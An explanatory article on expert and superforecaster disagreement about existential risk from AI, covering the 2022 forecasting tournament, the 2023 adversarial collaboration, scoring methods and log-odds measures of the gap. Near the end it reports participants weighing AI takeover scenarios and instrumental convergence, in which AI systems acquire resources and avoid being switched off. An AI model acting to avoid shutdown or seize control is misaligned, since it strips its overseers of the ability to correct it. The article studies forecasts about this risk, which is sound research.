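# Persistent disagreement on AI risk after structured exchange between skeptics and concerned experts

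## Structured exchange about AI risk and how agreement is measured

In a structured exchange, people on two sides of a question record their forecasts, work through tasks that make each side deal with the other's reasons, and then forecast again. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, used this method on the question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. Both times, the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started. How surprising that is depends on what one could expect from such an exchange and how one measures the distance between two probabilities.

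### The claim in dispute

The claim is that advanced AI could end humanity, or permanently cripple it, before 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the definition that allowed people to forecast this in the 2023 exchange. AI causes an "existential catastrophe" if humanity goes extinct, or if a collapse begins before 2100 that keeps the world population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed nine people in ten and left the rest to rebuild over a few thousand years would not qualify, so a person can expect terrible things from AI and still give a low probability.

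Rosenberg and colleagues sorted participants by their probability estimates of AI risk. The "skeptics" had earlier put the chance of extinction through AI below 1%. The organisers expected the "concerned" participants to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. "Skeptic" therefore refers to a low estimate and does not imply indifference. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance.

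### Why argument might help, and why debate often fails

People who disagree have often seen different evidence. An AI safety researcher knows experiments and arguments that a generalist has not come across, and the generalist may know better how often confident predictions of upheaval have failed. If they share what they know and both weigh it sensibly, their views should move closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* using Bayesian agents, idealised reasoners who revise their probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Among such reasoners, it would be puzzling if four months of discussion changed nobody's mind. It is less puzzling, they add, if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades.

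Ordinary scholarly debate is also a poor way to pass on reasons. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose own work was criticised in such debates for years, described the usual cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder. The critic caricatures the target's position, refutes the weakest argument in the caricature and declares the whole position destroyed, and the reply concedes nothing. Kahneman called this "angry science". Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022) add in *Keep your enemies close* that behavioural scientists have great freedom in how they measure a concept, so each camp can choose the measurements that protect its own theory, and contradictory claims survive for decades.

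### Adversarial collaboration

Kahneman's alternative grew out of a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They had run many experiments together on an effect of apparent motion but could not agree on the role of attention in it. He designed a study and got Treisman to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she found a plausible way to reconcile it with her view. This happened several times. Then she designed a test of his theory, and when the result went against him, he found a way to reconcile it with his own view.

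Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. He explained that before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory and struggle to find the extra assumption that would rescue it. Once they know the result, they can work backward to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier. People therefore go back on their commitments in good faith.

Kahneman later worked out a protocol for adversarial collaboration, a joint project between opponents, and tried it in a dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about whether people stop judging "A and B" to be more likely than "A" alone when the problem is stated in frequencies ("how many out of 100?"). Barbara Mellers, whom both men trusted, served as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the protocol, in which both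 parties agree on the tests that should resolve the dispute and carry them out with the arbiter's help. Kahneman's experience with Treisman shaped the details. Participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another experiment. The arbiter keeps the records, because opponents will later argue about what they had predicted. The three believed that their method was new until Edwin Locke told them otherwise. An *Erratum* (2001) credits Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with an earlier collaboration of the same kind, published in 1988.

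Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania best known for his research on forecasting, has since promoted the method and co-wrote the reports on both AI exchanges. The university's Adversarial Collaboration Project asks opponents to do the following:

- state each other's positions so that each side feels fairly described;
- design a test that both consider fair and that both agree, before seeing any results, could change their minds;
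- publish the results together, whoever wins.

The second rule is the hardest to apply to AI, because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will have destroyed humanity by 2100. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on an online forum, proposed such a project but warned that if both sides argued mainly from thought experiments, they might find nothing that settled the matter. Even Kahneman and Treisman, who could run experiments, needed eight years to publish a joint paper. The organisers of the 2023 exchange replaced the experiment with questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030, and asked participants to say in advance how each answer would change their probability of catastrophe.

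### How often opponents change their minds

Kahneman expected even successful adversarial collaborations to change few minds. The best evidence on this is *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), which reports answers from 29 scholars across 13 projects. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Nobody said that the results had favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. The figures rely on memory, and they probably make the method look more effective than it is, because every respondent had finished or nearly finished a project. Still, a lack of movement need not mean stubbornness. One arbiter had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but said that the results so far had not warranted it, because they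 tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a study in political psychology, tested whether conservatives, or extremists of any kind, are slower than others to revise their beliefs. The collaborators, who disagreed on the question, listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used and discarded every one that any of them thought flawed. The only measure left was how far people shift their opinion of a statement after reading evidence for it. Across 6,181 Americans, each additional standard deviation of self-described conservatism was associated with a shift smaller by about one point or less, on a scale from −100 to 100. For extremism, the shift was smaller by 1 to 1.5 points.

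All the opponents accepted the size and direction of these effects. They also agreed that the results could be read as support for conservative rigidity, because they were in the predicted direction, or for symmetry, because they were close to zero. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect had to be to count. Opponents can therefore agree on a method and its results and still draw different conclusions.

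Opposing camps do sometimes move closer to agreement. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) addressed a dispute about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. A language model sorted the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the opposing researchers then refined. After both camps saw the results of two experiments, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. But their question was narrow, and an experiment could answer it directly.

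### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 exchange had a more competitive format. In an ordinary forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy, so someone with a good argument has no particular reason to share it.

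Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed to pay for good arguments as well. In their "hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament" an explanation earns credit according to how much it improves the forecasts of the people who read it:

persuasiveness = average over readers of [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading, Δ is the change after reading, and y is the outcome. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation earns 0.24. If it does not happen, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the explanation loses 0.16. An adversarial collaboration relies on good faith and an arbiter to keep people honest, while the tournament lowers the score of a writer who misleads others.

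However, the formula needs a known outcome, and a question about 2100 does not have one yet. Karger and colleagues suggested reciprocal scoring instead, in which two separate teams of strong forecasters each predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days. If the teams cannot collude, each does best by working out what careful people would conclude, which should also be its own best guess at the truth. The method's clear weakness, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

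*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the recruiting notice for the 2022 event, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers wanted superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction, and experts on the various risks. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' records comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one comparison in which the average question stayed open for 214 days.

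Even the short-range record is under some dispute. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers describes a 2024 argument, based on a reanalysis of the original tournaments, that some forecasters may have looked better than they were because they could choose easier questions, and proposes to settle this by adversarial collaboration too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on 38 of the 2022 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, so neither group can ask the other to defer on that basis.

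### Three ways to measure a gap

A probability forecast can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A forecast of 20% gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50% has log odds of 0, while 20% has log odds of about −1.4, 1% about −4.6 and 0.1% about −6.9.

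The reason for bothering with odds is Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's prior odds by this ratio, which is the same as adding its logarithm to their log odds. Two people who assign the same likelihood ratio to a piece of news therefore move the same distance in log odds, wherever they started.

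Suppose two hypothetical people, Tom and Ines, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 50%, respectively. They might hear alarming news that both consider twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so both double their odds. Or they might hear reassuring news, and both halve their odds.

| | Tom | Ines | Gap in percentage points | Ines's figure divided by Tom's | Gap in log odds |
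|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 50% | 49 | 50 | 4.6 |
| After alarming news | 2.0% | 66.7% | 64.7 | 34 | 4.6 |
| After reassuring news | 0.5% | 33.3% | 32.8 | 66 | 4.6 |

The alarming news widened the gap between Tom's and Ines's risk estimates in percentage points but narrowed it as a ratio. The gap in log odds stayed the same, because they interpreted the news the same way and neither moved toward the other's view. The reassuring news narrowed the gap in percentage points, widened it as a ratio, and again left it unchanged in log odds.

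Percentage points are the better measure for a government deciding what a precaution is worth, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Log odds are better for finding out whether one person has persuaded another. To reach Ines's 50%, Tom would need evidence that is 99 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and that Ines has not already counted. The choice of measure matters in an exchange that lasts for weeks, because news arrives in the meantime. If good news lowers everyone's odds, the gap in percentage points can shrink by a third, as it does for Tom and Ines, even though no argument has changed anyone's mind.

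Log odds also have a drawback, because they magnify differences between very small probabilities, which people may not report reliably. The step from 0.1% to 0.01% is less than a tenth of a percentage point but 2.3 units of log odds. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a result from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament: people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave extinction risks about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a weaker effect among experts, because most had settled views beforehand, and among superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities, but the tournament had not tested either group for it.

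## The 2022 tournament and its discussion phases

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview about the tournament with Karger, an economist who led the work with Tetlock and others. Karger and Tetlock had applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Shortly before, the philosopher Toby Ord had published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the main risks to humanity. Many people cited Ord's numbers, and Karger could find no systematic survey to compare them with.

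### Who took part

About 500 people applied as experts. Two analysts sorted them by their publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final group had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, just under a fifth of all participants. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

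Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. This probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend months forecasting them, and that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, the tournament understated the gap between the two groups.

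### The four phases

In the first phase, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. In the second, the organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields. In the third phase, the organisers merged these teams, and the two groups met for the first time. In the fourth phase, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts in every phase, and the organisers asked them to explain their reasoning each time. In total, participants wrote more than five million words.

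All participants had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament did not ask about the million-year collapse that the 2023 exchange would count as an existential catastrophe. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of training AI systems and the future of democracy. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to extinction.

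Karger followed the discussions as they happened. In some, a participant changed a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Others made no progress because an expert would cite Ord's estimate and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

### How the organisers paid for forecasts and arguments

For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. Explanations could also win cash prizes, and teammates voted on which comments had been most useful. Voting was easier to run than the formula Karger and colleagues had proposed, but less strict, because teammates could vote for an explanation that misled them.

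On the long-run questions, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. The organisers could score these two predictions straight away, using the reciprocal scoring described above. They did not score participants' own forecasts, and the published medians mostly come from those.

Karger and his collaborators had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. One group received no reward for accuracy, another received a reward for accuracy, and the third received a reward for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. This suggests that reciprocal scoring makes people think harder, but it does not show that thinking harder improves forecasts about 2100.

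The predictions also showed how well participants understood each other. In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues report that people with strong views about AI risk overestimated how much long-run risk others saw. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction through AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Most participants gave low numbers, so anyone with a low number who assumed that others agreed would have scored well. This explains the difference more simply than the idea that better forecasters see less risk. The score measures how well people know the group's opinions, which may be wrong.

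### What the groups forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in those fields. For risks from any cause, they are all the experts in the tournament. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
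| Catastrophe through AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 1.8 |

Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by about half a percentage point for nuclear war and 2.6 points for AI. Measured as a ratio or in log odds, the two gaps were nearly the same, but both groups considered extinction from nuclear war much less likely. A government would therefore have more reason to care about the disagreement on AI. The two cases are equally puzzling for someone who wants to know why experts and generalists differ, and an explanation that applies only to AI is probably incomplete.

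The experts' figure for a catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', but their figure for one caused by AI was almost six times as high. Subtracting the AI figures leaves roughly 8% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters. This calculation is rough, because medians do not add up exactly and the AI figure comes from a smaller set of experts, but it suggests that the groups were fairly close on the combined risk from wars, pandemics and other causes. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) more likely than an AI catastrophe, although they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone.

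The superforecasters put the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1.8%, and the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction at 0.01%. One biology expert later recalled giving higher figures because of advances in synthetic biology, but failing to convince the superforecasters. The expert could not give all the reasons because the tournament prohibited sharing hazardous information. On AI, the same expert went along with the others' predictions, so not all the forecasts from the team phases were independent judgements.

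Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger concludes that experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. That seems right, but asteroid impacts have a long public record. Experts might still exaggerate where no such record exists, or superforecasters might rely too much on the lack of one.

It is unclear how literally to take any of these numbers. In the accompanying survey, members of the public first gave a median of 2% for extinction through AI by 2100, which lies between the forecasts of the two tournament groups. They then saw a list of unlikely events with their probabilities, such as death by lightning, and their median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two versions of the question therefore differed in more than the change to odds described in the previous section. When the researchers later removed the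 least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They probably meant "extremely unlikely" and had no particular figure in mind. The organisers had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview.

### How far the forecasts moved

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", but the median probability given to extinction through AI fell from 6% to 3% among the AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters.

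| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 | 2.5 |
| End of the tournament | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

The groups closed half the gap in percentage points but less than a fifth of it in log odds. Both medians fell, but the experts moved about two and a half times as far in log odds as the superforecasters. Good news that both groups interpreted in the same way would have moved them equally in log odds, so it would not explain this difference. Some experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments convincing. Karger also suggests that AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which may have reassured the experts in particular.

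A third possibility is that different people were answering. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If AI specialists left at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 of the 32 remained, and in a group that small a few departures can shift the median. The change was statistically significant at the 5% level, but that calculation assumes independent forecasts, and people who have spent months in the same teams do not forecast independently. Karger therefore puts little weight on it.

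Dropout matters much less for the size of the gap, because everyone made their first forecast privately and the experts' median was already 12 times the superforecasters' before the discussions began. Karger believes the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway. That may be true, but the organisers have no later forecasts from them to check this. The tournament is good evidence that the two groups disagreed and weaker evidence about how hard they are to persuade.

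### Agreement about the near term

Both groups expected AI to advance, but the superforecasters expected slower progress. The experts' median forecast for when an AI system would have a long list of advanced capabilities was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Their median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 were about $65 million and $35 million, respectively. These differences are small compared with the eightfold difference in their forecasts of extinction risk.

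Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, regardless of whether they were experts or superforecasters. The two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions hardly differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

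The groups disagreed about what capable AI would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. This was one of the largest disagreements outside the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Someone can expect AI to write bestsellers and still think that companies, regulators and people's habits will adapt to it slowly.

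Several further things have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction. According to the organisers' summary of the discussions, the more worried participants expected rapid progress to continue, doubted that developers would get AI systems to act in line with human values, and thought people would use the systems anyway. The less worried expected progress to slow and were more hopeful about the technical problem and regulation. Some added that killing everyone, including people in remote places, would be extremely hard.

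Modest disagreements at each step can compound into a large one. Suppose extinction requires four things to happen, and one person gives each a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The result is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. Someone who gives each step 25% ends up at about 0.4%. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two medians in the tournament.

Part of the gap could also come from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. In one survey, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if human-level or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Even the higher figure is a third of what AI experts gave without that assumption.

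Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which they take as a sign that people were looking for confirming evidence. The pattern could also arise without this bias. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially and someone who expects steady growth can make similar forecasts for the next two years but very different ones for the next fifty, as Karger notes in the interview. The tournament can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that forecasts will be similar for the short run and differ for the long run.

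Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined a world with no existing efforts and $50 billion to spend. Although they considered AI risk small, they probably thought it had received too little money so far.

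### Complaints about the discussion

Many participants thought the exchange had not been a fair test of argument. Damien Laird, a participant, had often changed views in conversation but could not remember doing so in a written comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Laird wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought discussion had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months. McCluskey also complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions, when a few central ones about AI deserved most of the time.

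*Open Thread 222*, a recruiting notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked for about three hours a week for a few months, and Karger put the total at about 50 hours. Someone who tried to cover all 59 questions would have had about 50 minutes for each, including reading, writing and replying to others. The order of the phases also made discussion between the groups harder. One participant pointed out that people met the other group only after months of work, when they were tired and loyal to their own team, and the organisers no longer required them to post.

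Some of the work was careless. One participant remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Another estimated that only a third of their team joined the discussion.

Karger replies that critics can always say people should have spent more time, and that this tournament demanded more than earlier surveys had. But he told Rodriguez and Harris that some conversations had sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand, and that he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debate more. The organisers have a record of every comment and forecast, so they could check whether the people who argued most also changed their forecasts most. That would not settle whether arguing caused the changes, since people who like to argue may also differ in how easily they change their minds.

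### Complaints about knowledge

McCluskey also thought that many superforecasters knew too little about AI. They had read about decades of hype and assumed that the latest progress was more of the same. One of them believed that nobody knew how an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey made some progress with that person by pointing to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. But the superforecaster probably had similar doubts that the two never discussed. A skeptical participant made a similar complaint about the worried camp, saying that most had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with its best critics.

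Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a related objection after the results came out. Rosenberg and colleagues quote his suggestion that many participants had barely met the arguments about extinction before, perhaps including some of the "AI experts", who might work on something like robot arms. He thought even a clever person could not absorb those arguments in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics.

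The organisers' survey gives Alexander's premise some support. Only 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 44% of the experts. The experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, but the category "AI expert" does not show how many of the 32 had studied the case for extinction closely.

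The survey cannot show that more knowledge would have made the superforecasters more worried. People who already fear AI are more likely to spend hundreds of hours studying its dangers, so a link between study and worry would be weak evidence that study causes worry. The superforecasters' forecasts for AI capabilities were also fairly close to the experts', so they are unlikely to have dismissed all recent progress as hype.

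People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This pattern is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge about AI, because someone who has never heard the arguments about AI has no reason to worry less about nuclear weapons. Karger suspects the pattern reflects a general view of how fragile the world is, though he notes that a person might also expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

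Participants also worried about the organisers' background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put extinction through AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it. To test this, the organisers would have had to give some participants a different list.

In 2023, the organizers responded to the complaints about time and knowledge by bringing together 22 people, most of them chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI, to discuss only that topic for eight weeks.

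## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and how far each side moved

The 2023 collaboration ran from 1 April to 31 May. Its organisers wanted to know whether the disagreement would persist in a better setting than the written threads of 2022, so they added regular video calls between opponents, most led by a moderator. Josh Rosenberg led the project, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in March 2024.

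### Who took part

The organisers chose 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had impressed the research team or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

To find 11 concerned participants, the organisers first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, to recommend people who could argue the worried side well. They then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, including people at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of those they chose had good public records on short-run forecasts.

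Open Philanthropy's staff also recommended the skeptics' background reading, and one of the outside experts who answered the skeptics' questions worked there. For the main question, AI would count as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of the foundation's researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. Because the foundation funds work on AI risk, it was a sensible place to look for good advocates of concern, who critics had complained were missing from the tournament. It would have been worse at identifying the best skeptics, but the organisers chose the skeptics themselves.

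Choosing participants who strongly disagreed limits what the result can show. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and the median skeptic gave 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The initial estimates of the AI experts and superforecasters of 2022 had differed by a factor of 12. The skeptics had also already spent months in a tournament where others explained why they feared AI, and had stayed below 1%. A second failure to persuade them is therefore weak evidence about how people without settled views would respond.

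The two groups' forecasts nearly met. Rosenberg and colleagues list every participant's forecasts. The most worried skeptic began at 3% and the least worried concerned participant at 4%, and they ended at 2% and 2.4%. The concerned group's initial forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, and one skeptic began at 1 in 100 million. The 22 participants' forecasts look more like a continuous range, with no clear break in the middle, than the two camps the medians suggest.

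### Eight weeks of work

The organisers asked the skeptics to start by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on the risk from AI. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned participants had no comparable introduction to the case for skepticism. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern changes skeptics' minds than of the reverse.

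Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

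Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such questions. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent roughly ten minutes on each question, except for four that they worked on for about an hour each.

The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week over eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid by the hour up to the maximum. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The extra reading and question sessions account for some of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics also met more deadlines and kept in closer touch by email, which may mean they were more conscientious.

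The skeptics spent 80 hours on the exchange, so it is hard to accuse them of ignoring the other side's case. That charge is more plausible against the concerned participants, who spent 31 hours, although people who already worked on AI had less to catch up on.

The project included 35 one-hour calls with two participants each, or about three hours per person. A typical skeptic therefore spent around 4% of their time on the project talking to an opponent with a moderator present, and most of the rest reading, forecasting and writing.

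### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows the median forecasts of existential catastrophe through AI by 2100. The last three columns are calculated from the medians.

| | Concerned participants | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Concerned figure divided by skeptics' | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 250 | 5.8 |
| End | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.3 |

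The gap between the two groups' forecasts shrank by about 20% measured in percentage points, by a third measured as a ratio, and by 8% measured in log odds. The concerned group accounted for nearly all the change in percentage points and about 60% of the change in log odds. All 22 participants gave a forecast at the start and the end, so dropout cannot explain any of the change, though it might have in 2022.

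In a group of 11, however, the median is one person's forecast. The same concerned participant had the median forecast at the start and at the end, and went from 25% to 20%. If that person had not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%, even though five others lowered theirs. The skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% also depends on one person.

The averages moved differently from the medians. The concerned group's average fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, and the skeptics' fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The ratio between the averages hardly changed, and the gap in log odds shrank by only about 2%. Tom and Ines, the hypothetical pair in the first section, show much the same pattern when they hear good news and interpret it the same way. But a few high forecasts dominate an average, so the averages are no firmer evidence than the medians. On either measure, the groups' final forecasts differed by a factor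 of at least fifty.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five left them unchanged and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and one had a higher forecast only because of a corrected typing error. So half of the 22 participants moved toward the other side and four moved away from it. By comparison, about a third of scholars told Isch and colleagues that beliefs had shifted in their collaborations. But a move from 0.05% to 0.07% counts as a change in a forecast, and a scholar would probably never think to mention a shift that small.

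The changes made by the skeptic who began at 1 in 100 million are especially hard to interpret. On a call, the skeptic guessed that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upward. A consistent forecaster expects future rises and falls to balance out, so anyone who foresees only rises should raise the forecast now. The skeptic raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Together, the two increases added 4.6 to the log odds, almost as much as the gap between the groups' medians, but only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point to the forecast.

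### Why people changed their forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues also give participants' reasons. Six of the concerned participants changed their forecasts:

| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | Forum discussions and short forecasts drew attention to AI takeovers that leave some people alive |
| 60% | 30% | Public and political attention made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
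| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct looked less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Further thought about regulation, which the first forecast had left out |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Three of the six cited society's response to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a more capable model, and regulators and the public were paying attention. The participant who went from 60% to 30% mentioned a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures. These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell in total, and anyone who followed the news that spring could have made the same revision without joining the project.

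Still, the news may have strengthened the argument, made by several skeptics, that people would react to dangerous AI in time, since the public response was evidence for it. The participant who went from 21% to 18% did not mention any event, only deeper thought about regulation, which conversations with skeptics may have prompted. People who already expected society to respond had less reason to lower their forecasts when it began to do so. That could explain why the skeptics' median did not fall too, although at least one skeptic said that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made government regulation seem more likely.

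The clearest case of persuasion in the concerned group is a participant who lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% and credited the forum. This person moved those 10 percentage points to a future in which AI takes over and humanity survives, at least for a while, so they had become less sure that everyone would die but were still about as worried that AI would take control.

One skeptic's estimate rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, the largest increase in percentage points among the skeptics. This person had thought about a period in which AIs gain influence over people without yet being clearly superior, and had come to take more seriously the possibility of an AI with no connection to humans. Another skeptic raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after discussing the idea, which is that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as acquiring resources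 and avoiding being switched off. The same participant later decided that regulation would hold back open-source AI and slow the technology down, and finished with an overall estimate of 2%, down from 3% at the start.

Other skeptics were mostly correcting their own estimates. One halved a forecast of 0.2% after a step-by-step calculation gave a figure a hundred times lower. Another raised a forecast after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, then lowered it after working out that the economic threshold implied the deaths of at least 85% of humanity. A third doubled a forecast at one point because most other people's were higher, but still ended at a fifth of the starting figure.

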